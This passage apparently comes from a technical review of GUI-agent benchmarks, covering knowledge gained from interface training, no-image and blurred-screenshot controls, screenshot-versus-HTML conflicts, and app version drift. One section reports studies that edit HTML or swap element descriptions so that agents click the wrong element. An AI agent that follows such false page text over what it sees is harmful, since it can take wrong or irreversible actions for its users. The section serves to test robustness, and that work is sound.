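Developers usually turn a general model into a GUI agent by fine-tuning it on recorded tasks, and often then use reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. Shi and colleagues argue that this training improves reasoning, planning and grounding but adds little new knowledge about interfaces. *GUI-CIDER* similarly argues that models trained this way memorise sequences of actions instead of learning why those actions work.

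The table compares three pairs of models, each with a general model followed by a version with interface training. The group scores are calculated from the published sub-task scores. The same general model appears twice because two teams tested it and got different results.

| Model | Interface | Interaction | Procedure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.3 | 47.2 | 26.9 | 45.2 |
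| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 56.7 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tested for Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 85.0 | 58.4 | 70.9 | 67.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 85.0 | 65.8 | 75.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tested for GUI-CIDER | 74.3 | 56.5 | 73.6 | 65.2 |
| GUI-CIDER-8B | 75.8 | 57.9 | 74.7 | 66.5 |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B was built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B but scored slightly lower overall. Its score fell most on predicting the effects of actions, from 51.7% to 22.2%, which is no better than guessing among four options. It improved most on judging whether a task is complete, from 16.2% to 38.7%. Guessing among three options would give 33%, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B had done much worse than chance, and it may have answered "unknown" too often.

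Scores at or below chance suggest that these models had trouble with the format as well as the content. Shi and colleagues found that UI-TARS sometimes reasoned to one answer but gave another, ignored the marks on the screenshot, and made mistakes about simple details such as colours and quantities. A model trained to output clicks could become worse at answering quiz questions without losing any knowledge of applications. In this comparison, interface training didn't improve the quiz score, but it may still have added knowledge.

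There is better evidence that UI-TARS still lacked particular facts. It failed all 32 attempts at a task that involved adding a note to a slide, because it kept inserting comments or text boxes instead of opening the notes pane from the View menu. When the researchers gave it the missing information, it completed the task. This is close to testing the model by supplying a missing fact, although the information may have amounted to instructions for the whole task. The result also doesn't show what the training had added elsewhere.

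The strongest evidence on the other side comes from GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which answered 176 more questions correctly than the general model it started from. Its developers had deliberately added knowledge. They turned manuals, tutorials and forum posts into questions and answers, and they trained GUI-Owl-1.5 on a commercial model's descriptions of how each recorded action changed the screen.

The gains fit the second kind of material better than the first. Both models answered 676 of the 795 interface questions correctly. The improvement came from 129 more correct answers on interaction questions and 47 more on procedure questions. Perhaps the manuals covered little of what the interface questions ask about, or the general model had already learned it. The training also included grounding and reinforcement learning, so these scores don't show how much the added knowledge contributed.

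*GUI-CIDER* isolates the effect of knowledge somewhat better because its extra training used only text. A model turned recorded tasks into written plans and explanations of what each action changed and why. The team removed repetitive passages, favoured passages containing words such as "because", and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the resulting text before any ordinary fine-tuning.

The overall score rose from 65.23% to 66.51%, about 45 more right answers. The paper describes this as clearly closing the knowledge gap and stresses that the result nearly equals Claude Sonnet 4.5's 66.53%, but the general model was already within 1.3 points of Claude. The two teams' scores for that same general model differ by 2.6 points, twice the gain, so the gain is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in testing. Some of the text came from GUI-Odyssey, a collection of recorded phone tasks that also supplied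 material for GUI Knowledge Bench, so familiarity with those apps could account for part of the gain.

The effect on choosing actions was small too. On AITZ, a set of recorded Android tasks, the text raised the share of correct steps from 40.8% to 42.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 58.2%, and combining the two raised it to 60.3%. Fine-tuning taught the model something useful about what to do next, whether or not it could have answered quiz questions about it.

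*GUI-CIDER* also trained OS-Atlas-Pro-7B on its text, although that model had already had extensive interface training. As the amount of text grew, OS-Atlas chose fewer correct actions, while Qwen3-VL-8B chose more. The paper suggests that the earlier training had damaged OS-Atlas's ability to learn from language. That is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and one specialised model is a small sample.

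Such damage doesn't seem inevitable. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists a score of 89.9 for its interface-trained model on Tau2-Bench, a test of agents that use software tools while talking to customers. The general-purpose Qwen3.5-27B scored 89.2, and four other interface-trained models scored between 6.1 and 48.9. Those four started from different general models, so their low scores don't show how much ability each one lost.

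The simplest test of the dispute would be to ask a general model the same knowledge questions before and after fine-tuning it on recorded tasks in the ordinary way. *GUI-CIDER* includes both versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, but it reports GUI Knowledge Bench results only for the general model and a version trained on text.

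## Checking whether an answer came from the pixels, the text or memory

A model can correctly answer that the travel app's globe icon opens the language and currency panel without using the image of the icon. If the accessibility tree lists the element as "Language and currency", the model only has to copy the label. The wording of the answer options may also reveal the answer. Or the model may have learned about the app in training, in which case it would give the same answer if the screen were blank.

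An ordinary score combines answers drawn from the pixels, the text and memory. To separate these sources, a tester reruns the same questions with one source removed or altered and everything else unchanged, then measures how far the score falls.

| Control | What the tester does | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Sends the question without the screenshot | Any text, and memory |
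| Black image | Replaces the screenshot with a black picture | The same, but in the usual input format |
| Mismatched screenshot | Attaches the screenshot from another question | Any text, memory, and habits of layout that the two screens share |
| Blurred screenshot | Blurs the picture until small words are unreadable | Any text, memory, positions and rough shapes |
| Altered text | Removes the accessibility tree or changes a value in it | The picture and memory |

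A model's score without the image has to be compared with the score from random guessing rather than with zero. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25% on average, so a model that scores 45% without the image is using information from the text or from memory.

### How to leave the picture out

The result of a no-image control depends on how the prompt is worded. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1 without images on academic, medical and microscopy questions, using either the ordinary prompt or one that also said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when asked to guess, so a tester who uses only that prompt will underestimate how much the model can answer without the image.

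Given the ordinary prompt without a screenshot, a model may reply that it can't see one. This counts as a wrong answer even if the model knew the right one, so testers should report refusals separately. Refusals may be less common than expected. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without attaching them, and on average the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time.

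### The wrong picture still helps

*GUI-Primitives* (August 2026) reports three controls on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In each of the benchmark's 994 items, the model must click an element described by its position, such as the icon to the right of a named button. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Picture | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenshot | 22.0% | 219 |
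| Blurred screenshot | 16.7% | 166 |
| Screenshot from another item | 14.8% | 147 |
| Blank canvas | 6.5% | 65 |

The fall to 6.5% is good evidence that the model needed a picture for most of its right answers. The team draws a similar conclusion from the mismatched screenshots, but the model kept two-thirds of its score with those, probably because software generated 704 of the 994 items from one template, with a toolbar at the top, a list on the left and a grid of tiles in the middle. Each mismatched screenshot also came from an item about the same spatial relation as the original. The target would often have been in roughly the same place on both screens, so the model could hit it using the wrong screenshot.

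The blur lowered the score by only 5.3 points. The team had decided before the test that a drop of ten points would count as a pass, and it reports that the result fell short. The small drop suggests that the model relies more on overall layout than on reading small text. That fits the generated screens, where the median target covers 1.3% of the picture, equivalent to a square about 164 pixels wide on a 1920 by 1080 display. A target that large is still easy to see after a blur that makes its label unreadable.

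These controls show very little about real software, because only about 8 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 219 right answers were on real screenshots. The model was right on 30.0% of the generated items but only 2.8% of the 290 items with real screenshots.

### Black screens in EvoGUI

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on EvoGUI, the benchmark of how screens change, in three conditions. The model received the normal screenshots, black images with the same prompt, or only a few facts about the task, such as the website's domain.

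| Task | Normal | Black images | Facts only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering screens | 28.1 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Type of action | 57.5 | 43.1 | 42.1 | 33.3 |
| Next screen | 70.8 | 49.1 | 49.6 | 49.9 |

Without the pictures, the model did no better than chance at ordering screens or choosing the next one, so both tasks pass the control, at least for this model.

The action task doesn't pass as clearly, because the model still scored about 10 points above random choice with black images. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the frequency of clicks. A program that always answers "click" would score 46.1%, slightly more than the model did with black images. With the real images, the model scored about 14 points higher than with black ones, but only 11 points higher than that program would. For this task, the constant answer is a better baseline than random choice.

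The normal scores come from a separate run made for this comparison. The same model scored 62.3% on action type in the main results, nearly 5 points higher than in this run, so small differences between the conditions mean little.

### A weak filter leaves easy questions behind

Some teams use the no-image control to remove questions instead of just reporting a score. Shi and colleagues gave questions for GUI Knowledge Bench to Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the screenshots and dropped the ones it could answer. They describe this step for the interface and procedure questions, but not for the interaction questions, which make up half of the benchmark.

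Many interaction questions offer screenshots as options, so a model would get little help from the text alone. Questions about typed text are easier to answer from the text alone, because their wrong options are altered copies of the right text. If the options were "hotels in Kyoto", "hotels in Kyotp", "hotels in" and "HOTELS IN kyoto", a model could pick the right one without seeing either screen.

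The filter also depends on what Qwen2.5-VL-7B knows. GPT-5 had instructions to write interface questions that nobody could solve without the screenshot, but the sample question about aligning objects breaks that rule. Anyone familiar with graphics editors could choose "Select more than one object" without seeing the picture. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B lacks that knowledge, the filter keeps the question, and a stronger model can answer it from memory.

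Models can also answer many questions in MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions about images, without seeing the images, even though its designers removed questions that text-only models could answer. When Asadi and colleagues left out the images, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the 1,730 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50% and Gemini 3 Pro 45%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. These aren't interface questions, so the percentages don't carry over to GUI Knowledge Bench, but a filter based on a 7-billion-parameter model can likewise leave in questions that other models can answer without the image.

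One remedy is to filter the questions with every model being evaluated. Asadi and colleagues did this for the three models above, dropping each question that any of them answered correctly without the image, and kept 428 of the 1,730. But at least one of three models guessing independently among four options would be right on about 58% of questions ($1-0.75^3 \approx 0.58$), so many of the removed questions may be good. Running each question several times with the options shuffled would discard fewer good questions.

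The filter removed questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer, and Shi's team also tested this model. The filter therefore probably lowered its score more than the scores of unrelated models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored about 6 points lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the interface questions. If the filter affected that gap, it probably narrowed it.

### When answering blind is the point

A question that a model can answer correctly without the image is flawed as a test of visual skill, but it may suit a test of prior knowledge. For example, a model that can describe from memory how to align objects in a graphics editor has useful knowledge of the software. Removing every question that can be answered without the image makes a test depend more on reading the screen.

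A model can also answer without seeing the images because of patterns in the test itself. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, offer a way to distinguish this from prior knowledge. They divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them with the answers, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested it on every part. If the model does much better than before training, the questions contain patterns that it could learn without images.

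On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, training raised the text-only score by 17.9 points. One reason is that more than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". Training barely changed the text-only score on MMMU, the academic test from which MMMU-Pro was made, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions without the images mostly by using knowledge they already have.

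The method would suit GUI Knowledge Bench, where GPT-5 wrote many of the questions and options. A large gain from training would suggest that patterns in GPT-5's writing give away answers. If training helped little but strong models still did well without the screenshots, prior knowledge would be the main remaining explanation, and those questions would be worth keeping under a separate heading.

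### When the screenshot and the text disagree

Removing the screenshot shows whether a model needed it, but not which source the model relies on when it has both a screenshot and a text description. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026; not the GUI-HalluBench team) tests this by making the two contradict each other. It uses 735 test cases, or probes, from websites, phone apps and desktop programs.

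In one probe, a button on a web page reads "Reservations". The model has to choose the button's text from fixed options, and the researchers change one input at a time:

- With the original screenshot and HTML, the two sources agree, and the model should answer "Reservations".
- With only the screenshot, the answer shows whether the model can read the button.
- With only the HTML, it shows whether the model can find the value in the text.
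- With the button covered and no HTML, it shows what the model would guess.
- With the original screenshot and HTML edited to say "Budget Truck", it shows which source the model follows.

The value on the screen always counts as correct. The main measure is the Perception-Fusion Gap, or PFG. It considers only the probes that the model read correctly from the screenshot alone, and gives the share of them on which the model switched to the false value once it also had the edited text:

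$$\mathrm{PFG} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,\mathrm{swap}} = b_i\right], \qquad C = \{\, i : \hat{y}_i^{\,\mathrm{pix}} = a_i^{*} \,\}.$$

Here $a_i^{*}$ is the value on the screen and $b_i$ is the false value in the text. The model's answer is $\hat{y}_i^{\,\mathrm{pix}}$ with the screenshot alone and $\hat{y}_i^{\,\mathrm{swap}}$ with the edited text added. The bracket is 1 if the model gave the false value and 0 otherwise.

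Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 buttons correctly from the screenshot. With the edited text added, it gives the false value for 45 of those 90 buttons and for 8 of the 10 it misread. It follows the text on 53 of the 100 probes, but its PFG is 45/90, or 50%. PFG excludes the other 8 because using the text is reasonable when the model can't read the button.

The table gives percentages for the 120 probes about text on web pages.

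| Model | Read correctly from the screenshot | Followed the edited text | PFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | 55 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90 | 61 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 41 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85 | 77 | 71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89 | 79 | 75 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92 | 51 | 45 |

All seven models could read the buttons, but they abandoned between 30% and 75% of their correct readings when the text contradicted those readings. Difficulty reading the buttons doesn't explain this. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the check on the four open models with a tight crop around the button, the models read 91% to 93% correctly, and the gap stayed within about 6 points of its earlier value.

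The false value seems to cause most of the switching. When the researchers blanked out Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal representation of that value, the answer returned to what was on the screen in 63% of cases, compared with 3% when they blanked out the same amount of randomly chosen text.

Following the text can be reasonable, though, because the prompt was neutral about which source to trust and a page's HTML is usually right. The text also helps when the picture is unclear. When the target was blurred but the text was accurate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 54% with the picture alone to 95% with both.

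Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Telling GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was the authoritative source cut its PFG from 51% to 5%. Putting the screenshot before the HTML cut the share of answers that followed the edited text from 55% to 24%. The PFG therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a benchmark that supplies both a screenshot and HTML should report their order.

This also affects the comparison with people. Two annotators who saw the same screenshots and text followed the false value 3% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is a failure rather than a sign of an ambiguous task. But the annotators had to pick the value on the screen, so their task was closer to the explicit instruction than to the neutral prompt. On web text, the annotators followed the false value 5% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4 with that instruction.

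### Conflicts that nobody made up

Disagreements created by editing HTML might not occur on real websites, so the team also looked for disagreements on 38 live sites. It found 225 and kept the 182 for which two annotators could confirm the value shown on screen. These 182 fall into two very different groups.

In 140 of the cases, a hidden label or tooltip differed from the visible text, and the four open models followed the hidden wording at most 8% of the time. In the other 42, the HTML was out of date because a price ticker, clock or counter changed after the crawler saved the HTML but before it took the screenshot. On these, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the old value 38% of the time, OS-Atlas-7B 45%, Qwen3-VL-30B 76% and InternVL3-8B 88%. These percentages are rough because the 42 cases come from just 11 sites, but an agent that saves the page and the screenshot at slightly different moments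 could have the same problem.

The phone probes test a related fault, in which the app's component tree lists an element that isn't on the screen. An earlier hand-check of Rico's screens found that 10.6% of the listed elements had no visible counterpart. Zhang and colleagues took 250 suspected cases, and two people agreed that 114 of the elements were absent. Given both the screenshot and the tree, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported 99% of those absent elements as visible, InternVL3-8B 94% and OS-Atlas-7B 75%.

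Qwen3-VL-30B did so for only 19%, but it was among the models most easily misled about text on web pages. A larger or newer model may therefore avoid one form of the problem but still have the other.

### Icons are harder to override

The effect was much weaker for phone controls without text. In 50 probes, each model had to identify the type of control in the picture, such as an icon, an image or a switch, while the text wrongly described it as a text label. Five general-purpose models followed the picture 80% to 98% of the time, but GPT-5.4-nano did so only 42% of the time and OS-Atlas-7B 40%.

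OS-Atlas-7B was trained extensively on interfaces, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a model to use text descriptions teaches it to trust them. This is plausible, but it is based on one specialised model.

The desktop results are less clear. The annotators often disagreed about whether a toolbar button with both a picture and words was an icon or a text label. On the 46 desktop probes with agreed answers, GPT-4o followed the false description 4% of the time, compared with 74% for InternVL3-8B.

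None of these probes tests whether a model can identify what an icon does. A model can recognize a globe as an icon rather than a text label and still infer its function from the accompanying text.

### One wrong click can end a task

Zhang and colleagues then tested models' actions in AndroidWorld and in MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks. They swapped the text descriptions of two elements without changing the screenshot, then asked three general-purpose models to click a named element by giving its number in the text list. The models clicked the element falsely described as the target 80% to 100% of the time.

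The answer format explains much of this, because a model that must reply with a number from the text list has to use the list. On phone screens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the false text in 90% of its clicks when it gave list numbers, but in only 11% when it gave coordinates. However, even with no conflict, it clicked wrongly 43% of the time with coordinates, against 4% with list numbers. When the researchers added a nonexistent element to the list and asked the model to click it, the model still gave coordinates for it in 84% of cases.

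To test whether agents recover from such mistakes, the team ran each model on 62 short web tasks, with up to six clicks each. The models completed 77% to 86% of the tasks when the text was accurate throughout, and 21% to 29% when it was false at the first step only.

After following the false text, the models still completed 41% to 63% of the tasks that normally needed one click. They completed at most 3% of the tasks that needed two or more clicks, even though every later description was correct.

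That near-total failure may be partly due to the tasks. Nearly half of the 62 involve clicking buttons in a set order, where an early mistake is probably impossible to undo. In the travel app, by contrast, an agent that opened the hotel map by mistake could press the back button. The result is therefore a better guide to how agents handle actions that can't be reversed, such as sending a message, than to how they handle actions that can.

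### Checking the picture before clicking

Three remedies were compared on the same web actions. The simplest tells the model to trust the screenshot. The second crops the chosen element out of the screenshot, asks the model whether the crop shows the target, and blocks the click if it doesn't. The third runs the same check but, if it fails, searches the other elements on the screen for a match. The ranges cover four open models, and all figures are percentages.

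| Remedy | Wrong or missing action | Followed the false text | Refused to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100 | 93–98 | 0 |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 95–100 | 92–97 | 0 |
| Check, then refuse | 96–100 | 22–38 | 59–77 |
| Check, then search again | 56–75 | 28–43 | 0 |

The instruction had almost no effect here, although it had worked well when GPT-5.4 answered questions. The models were different, but the answer format probably mattered more, because these models still had to choose from a list whose descriptions were false.

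Refusing is safer than clicking the wrong thing, but it doesn't complete the task. It can also block good actions. On AndroidWorld, the check raised the error rate to as much as 48% when there was no conflict. Searching again was the only remedy that reduced both kinds of failure, and it required about two extra model calls per action. Even so, more than half of the web actions with a conflict went wrong, and the error rate on crowded phone screens remained between 68% and 94%.

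### What the text may do to GUI-KRB

GUI-KRB supplies the marked element's attributes from the accessibility tree along with the screenshot. It does not report how these attributes affect scores, so their effect can only be inferred from the other tests.

An informative label, such as "Language and currency" for the globe, would make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, while a misleading one would make it look less so. If a developer had reused an old map button and left its label as "Map", a model that knew what the globe does might still answer that it opens a map. GUI-KRB would count this answer in its prior knowledge error rate, even though the model didn't lack the knowledge.

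Informative labels are probably a bigger concern than misleading ones, because labels are meant to describe what elements do. On the live websites, mismatched labels and tooltips rarely changed the models' answers, which is somewhat reassuring. But those questions were about visible text, which the models could read for themselves. An icon has no visible text to contradict a wrong label, so the label might influence the answer more.

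Testers could measure this by running the same 500 questions without the attributes, without the screenshot, and with only the task description. If removing the attributes lowered a model's accuracy from 85% to 70%, about 18% of its right answers would have depended on the text. Swapping in another element's attributes would show how easily a wrong label misleads the model.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in MMBench-GUI by leaving out accessibility trees, which they say is closer to real use. That makes a score easier to interpret, but many agents do receive the tree, and a screenshot-only test doesn't measure how it helps them or what errors it causes.

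A model's tendency to follow text also complicates the test in which a tester supplies a missing fact. If the model mistook the globe icon for a clock, a true sentence about the globe might still correct its answer, because the model gave the sentence more weight than the picture. To check for this, the tester could add a false sentence, such as "The globe opens a map", to questions the model had answered correctly. If many of those answers changed, the corrections from true sentences would be weaker evidence that the model had lacked the knowledge.

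## When correct knowledge goes out of date

A wrong answer about the travel app suggests outdated knowledge if the answer was right for an earlier version. Screenshots of the current version, even 5,000 of them, can't show whether it was.

To show that a model's knowledge is outdated, a tester needs at least two versions of the same app. The tester asks the same question about both, and a model with outdated knowledge should do better on the old one. But the new version may be harder, so it also helps to compare each version's release date with the model's training cutoff. If models trained before the update do better on the old version and models trained after it do better on the new one, a difference in difficulty can't explain the result.

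A fixed set of screenshots and answers can also penalise correct knowledge as apps change. A model that has learned the current version of an app may correctly describe what the globe icon does today and still be marked wrong, because the screenshot and its answer come from an older version.

Studies of interface drift, meaning changes in an app's appearance or workflow between versions, can fail to distinguish a model's outdated knowledge from outdated instructions given to it. These instructions might be recorded steps, a help page, or notes like the ones GUI-explorer retrieves. Even a model with current knowledge could follow old instructions to the wrong menu.

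### New looks and new routes

*MAGNET* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) divides drift into two kinds. In appearance drift, an element looks different but does the same thing, as when Twitter's icon became an X. The same would be true if the travel app replaced its globe with a coin. In workflow drift, the goal stays the same but the steps change, as they would if the app moved its currency setting to the account page.

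Changes in appearance and changes in workflow need different tests. Asking what the coin icon does would show whether a model understands the new design. But a model could identify every icon correctly and still start in the wrong menu, so testing for workflow drift requires asking the model for the steps in a task or having it carry out the task.

Appearance seems to change more often than workflow. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TransBench*, compared old and new Android versions of widely used Chinese apps and found significant visual differences in 74.6% of the screenshots. For the SAGE study of September 2026, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, compared the steps needed for 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps. Only 44% of the tasks kept exactly the same steps. The other changes fell into a few groups:

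- The new version added or removed steps.
- The task started from a different place or followed a different route.
- A control had a new name.
- A detour distracted from the goal or led to a different one.

Old knowledge wouldn't necessarily fail on all of the remaining 56% of tasks. A renamed button counts as a change, but a model that reads the new name could probably continue. The effect also depends on how far apart the versions are. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a test of agents in 80 Chinese apps, reports that installing the latest versions two months later changed agents' scores by no more than 5%.

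### Does the model itself fall behind?

TransBench comes closest to comparing release dates with training dates. It tested how well models find interface elements, using about 5,700 instructions for old Android versions and 6,300 for new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the older models listed first.

| Model | Old versions | New versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
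| CogAgent | 76.04 | 75.70 | −0.34 |
| SeeClick | 46.86 | 46.42 | −0.44 |
| Aria-UI | 80.97 | 81.38 | +0.41 |
| OS-Atlas | 84.52 | 84.60 | +0.08 |
| UGround | 86.94 | 87.71 | +0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.87 | 90.29 | +1.42 |

Lu and colleagues point out that the two older models did better on old versions and the newer models on new ones. Outdated knowledge would produce this pattern, but the differences are tiny. With this many instructions, chance alone could produce gaps of 1 to 2 points, so only Qwen2.5-VL's gap stands out, and not by much. Also, the test measures grounding, which depends less on knowing an app than answering a question about what a button does.

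Models that researchers deliberately trained on one version of a website provide clearer evidence. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes a wiki, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces. Versions 1 to 5 run from the early web to modern design, and version 6 is a plain, minimal layout for the wiki and news sites. The goals and content stay the same across versions, and the agents receive no old instructions. The table gives the success rates of one small model, Qwen-3 4B, which read the pages as accessibility trees.

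| Trained on | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No version | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 hardly changed the model's score on that version but roughly halved its score on version 5. Training on version 5 did similar harm to its score on version 1. The model had learned habits that suited one interface and applied them to the other, where they didn't fit. If modern pages were simply harder, the score on version 1 would not have dropped.

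This is good evidence that a model's knowledge can go out of date, but it doesn't show how much that affects commercial models, which learn from many versions at once. The model trained on five versions scored 29.7% on the sixth, which it had never seen, so training on varied versions may protect against drift. However, it also had more training examples, which could explain part of its higher scores. Another model in the study, Qwen-3 4B Thinking, fell from 29.1% to 14.6% on version 1 after being trained on it, so its losses elsewhere may be due to general damage from the training rather than outdated knowledge.

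### Newer programs can be easier

Deskif-Bench, published in October 2026, found that agents had the least difficulty with the newest release of a program. If outdated knowledge were the main problem, the newest release should have been the hardest. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) tested two models on 255 tasks in six desktop programs, using four releases of each program. Each task requires a saved result, such as a map or a slide deck, that all four releases can produce. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

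Both models had a higher success rate on the newest release of every program than on the oldest. The table shows two of the programs, QGIS (mapping) and LibreOffice Impress (presentations).

| Program | Oldest release | Newest release | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QGIS | 3.10.14 | 3.44.9 | 41% → 69% | 33% → 65% |
| Impress | 6.4.7.2 | 24.8.7.2 | 40% → 58% | 33% → 52% |

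The agents controlled the programs by writing code instead of using the screen, so the results reflect changes in programming commands rather than in icons and menus. In one QGIS task, the agent had to colour countries by GDP in bands of equal width. In the old release it had to construct eleven bands one by one, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single command that creates all the bands from a specified width, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns.

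Wu, Tao and Guo attribute the gains partly to commands that are easier to find and partly to commands that do more at once. Each explanation fits one model better than the other. On QGIS tasks that Haiku solved in every release, it needed about 30% fewer operations in the newest release but explored just as much. DeepSeek explored about 30% less but used slightly more operations.

Deskif-Bench therefore mainly measures how easy each release is for the same model. Outdated knowledge could still have lowered the models' scores on the newest releases, with better commands more than making up for the loss. The models may also know recent releases better than old ones, and so make mistakes on old software by expecting commands that didn't exist yet. Running the same tasks with models whose training ended at different times would help separate these effects.

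### Old steps on a new version

Outdated instructions are easier to study, because a researcher can change them without retraining the model. Han's team gave three fine-tuned models correct steps from the old versions of apps, and the models succeeded noticeably less often on the new versions. This comparison doesn't establish that the old steps caused the drop, since the new versions may have been harder anyway. Finding out would require testing the models on the new versions without any instructions.

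*REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, September 2026) tested a small phone agent on five tasks in each of nine Android apps. The agent could reuse paths recorded on earlier runs, such as "tap the globe, then tap the currency row". On the new versions of the apps, it succeeded 47.7% of the time with no recorded paths, 37.6% with paths from the old version and about 93% with paths from the new one. The model was the same each time, so the differences come from the recorded paths rather than the model's own knowledge.

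The old paths often failed without raising an error. The program identifies each element by its type, label, position and place in the accessibility tree, so after an update an element may still match even though it now does something else. In the travel app, the globe might stay in the same corner but open only a list of languages. The agent would tap it and notice the problem only when it couldn't find the currency row. In 62.2% of runs, a step that the update had broken still matched an element, and the agent typically noticed three steps later.

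The loss averaged 8.4 points when elements had only moved and 12.7 when the new version added a dialog or permission request. The loss from a typical update is probably smaller, because the researchers picked releases that changed something along a recorded path.

REBASE reduces the damage by checking that the element is there before each recorded step, and that the next screen matches the recorded one afterwards. If either check fails, a stronger model in the cloud generates a replacement. It starts with limited evidence, such as the changed part of the accessibility tree, and uses a screenshot only if it needs one. With these repairs, success rose to 93.8%, about the same as with fresh paths. But because the second check comes after the action, it can't stop a mistaken tap from sending a message or paying for a hotel.

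Experience from older versions of an app doesn't always hurt an agent. *Beyond Static GUI Agent* (2026) describes a memory for software-testing agents and reports results on five successive versions of a finance app. By the last version, an agent with the memory reached 43% of the app's screens, compared with 23% without it. The memory kept growing as the versions changed, so the gain doesn't show that notes from the oldest version were still accurate. It may also matter that a testing agent uses notes to decide where to explore, whereas REBASE's agent repeats a fixed path.

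Deciding which old notes to keep is difficult too. MAGNET's agent stores pictures of elements and general routes for tasks, and it ranks them partly by the score

$$R = e^{-g/n},$$

where $g$ measures how long an entry has gone unused and $n$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved it. Suppose the old route to the currency setting has $n=50$ and $g=10$, while a route learned after an update has $n=2$ and $g=4$. The old route scores 0.82 and the new one 0.14. The agent also considers when it created each entry, which should help the new route, but a popular route can outlast the version it was made for.

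Sun and colleagues didn't test their agent on paired versions. On AndroidWorld, where the apps stay fixed, it scored 42.62% and the next-best agent with a memory scored 40.98%. Those percentages correspond to 26 and 25 successes out of 61, and a difference of one success is little evidence of an advantage, even without drift.

### Follow, partly follow or ignore

SAGE tries to teach the model to judge instructions before using them. It must decide whether to follow the supplied steps, follow them partly or ignore them. Han and colleagues write this as

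$$p(a \mid x, \pi) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x, \pi)\; p(a \mid x, \pi, r),$$

where $x$ is the goal, the current screen and the earlier actions, $\pi$ is the list of supplied steps, $r$ is one of the three judgements and $a$ is the next action. In practice the model doesn't add up the possibilities. It writes down one judgement with its reasons and then acts on it.

The judgement depends on whether the steps serve the same goal, whether they fit what the agent has already done and whether the current screen supports the next step. If all three hold, the model should follow the steps. If the goal is different, it should ignore them. Otherwise, it should identify which steps are still reliable. For training, the team explored real apps, recorded sequences of steps that worked and then corrupted copies of them in ways that resemble real updates.

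The table shows how supplied steps changed the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, at choosing the next action. Each figure is the difference in percentage points from the same trained model's accuracy without supplied steps.

| Supplied steps | Correct judgement | Ordinary training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follow | +13.06 | +20.41 |
| Reworded | Follow | +4.90 | +15.51 |
| Some steps missing | Partly follow | −1.63 | +8.98 |
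| Irrelevant steps added | Partly follow | +3.67 | +11.84 |
| Wrong ending | Partly follow | −3.67 | +8.16 |
| Route to another goal | Ignore | −1.63 | +6.12 |

The last row is odd because a model that ignored a useless route should do no better than it would without one, yet SAGE's model gained 6 points. The route came from the same app, so its first steps may have been right by accident. The model was also always given steps during its SAGE training, so it may do unusually badly without them, which would inflate every figure in its column. A fairer comparison is with models that had the same kind of training but no explicit labels for the three judgements. Across five models and three datasets, the labels raised the average gain from 5.6 to 7.9 points.

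The team also tested the judgements on real differences between app versions, using human-written labels. F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged 91 for "follow", 58 for "partly follow" and 62 for "ignore" across four models. (The paper's printed averages for the last two are about a point higher than its individual scores imply.) The models were good at recognising instructions that still worked but much worse at recognising partly outdated ones, which are common after an update.

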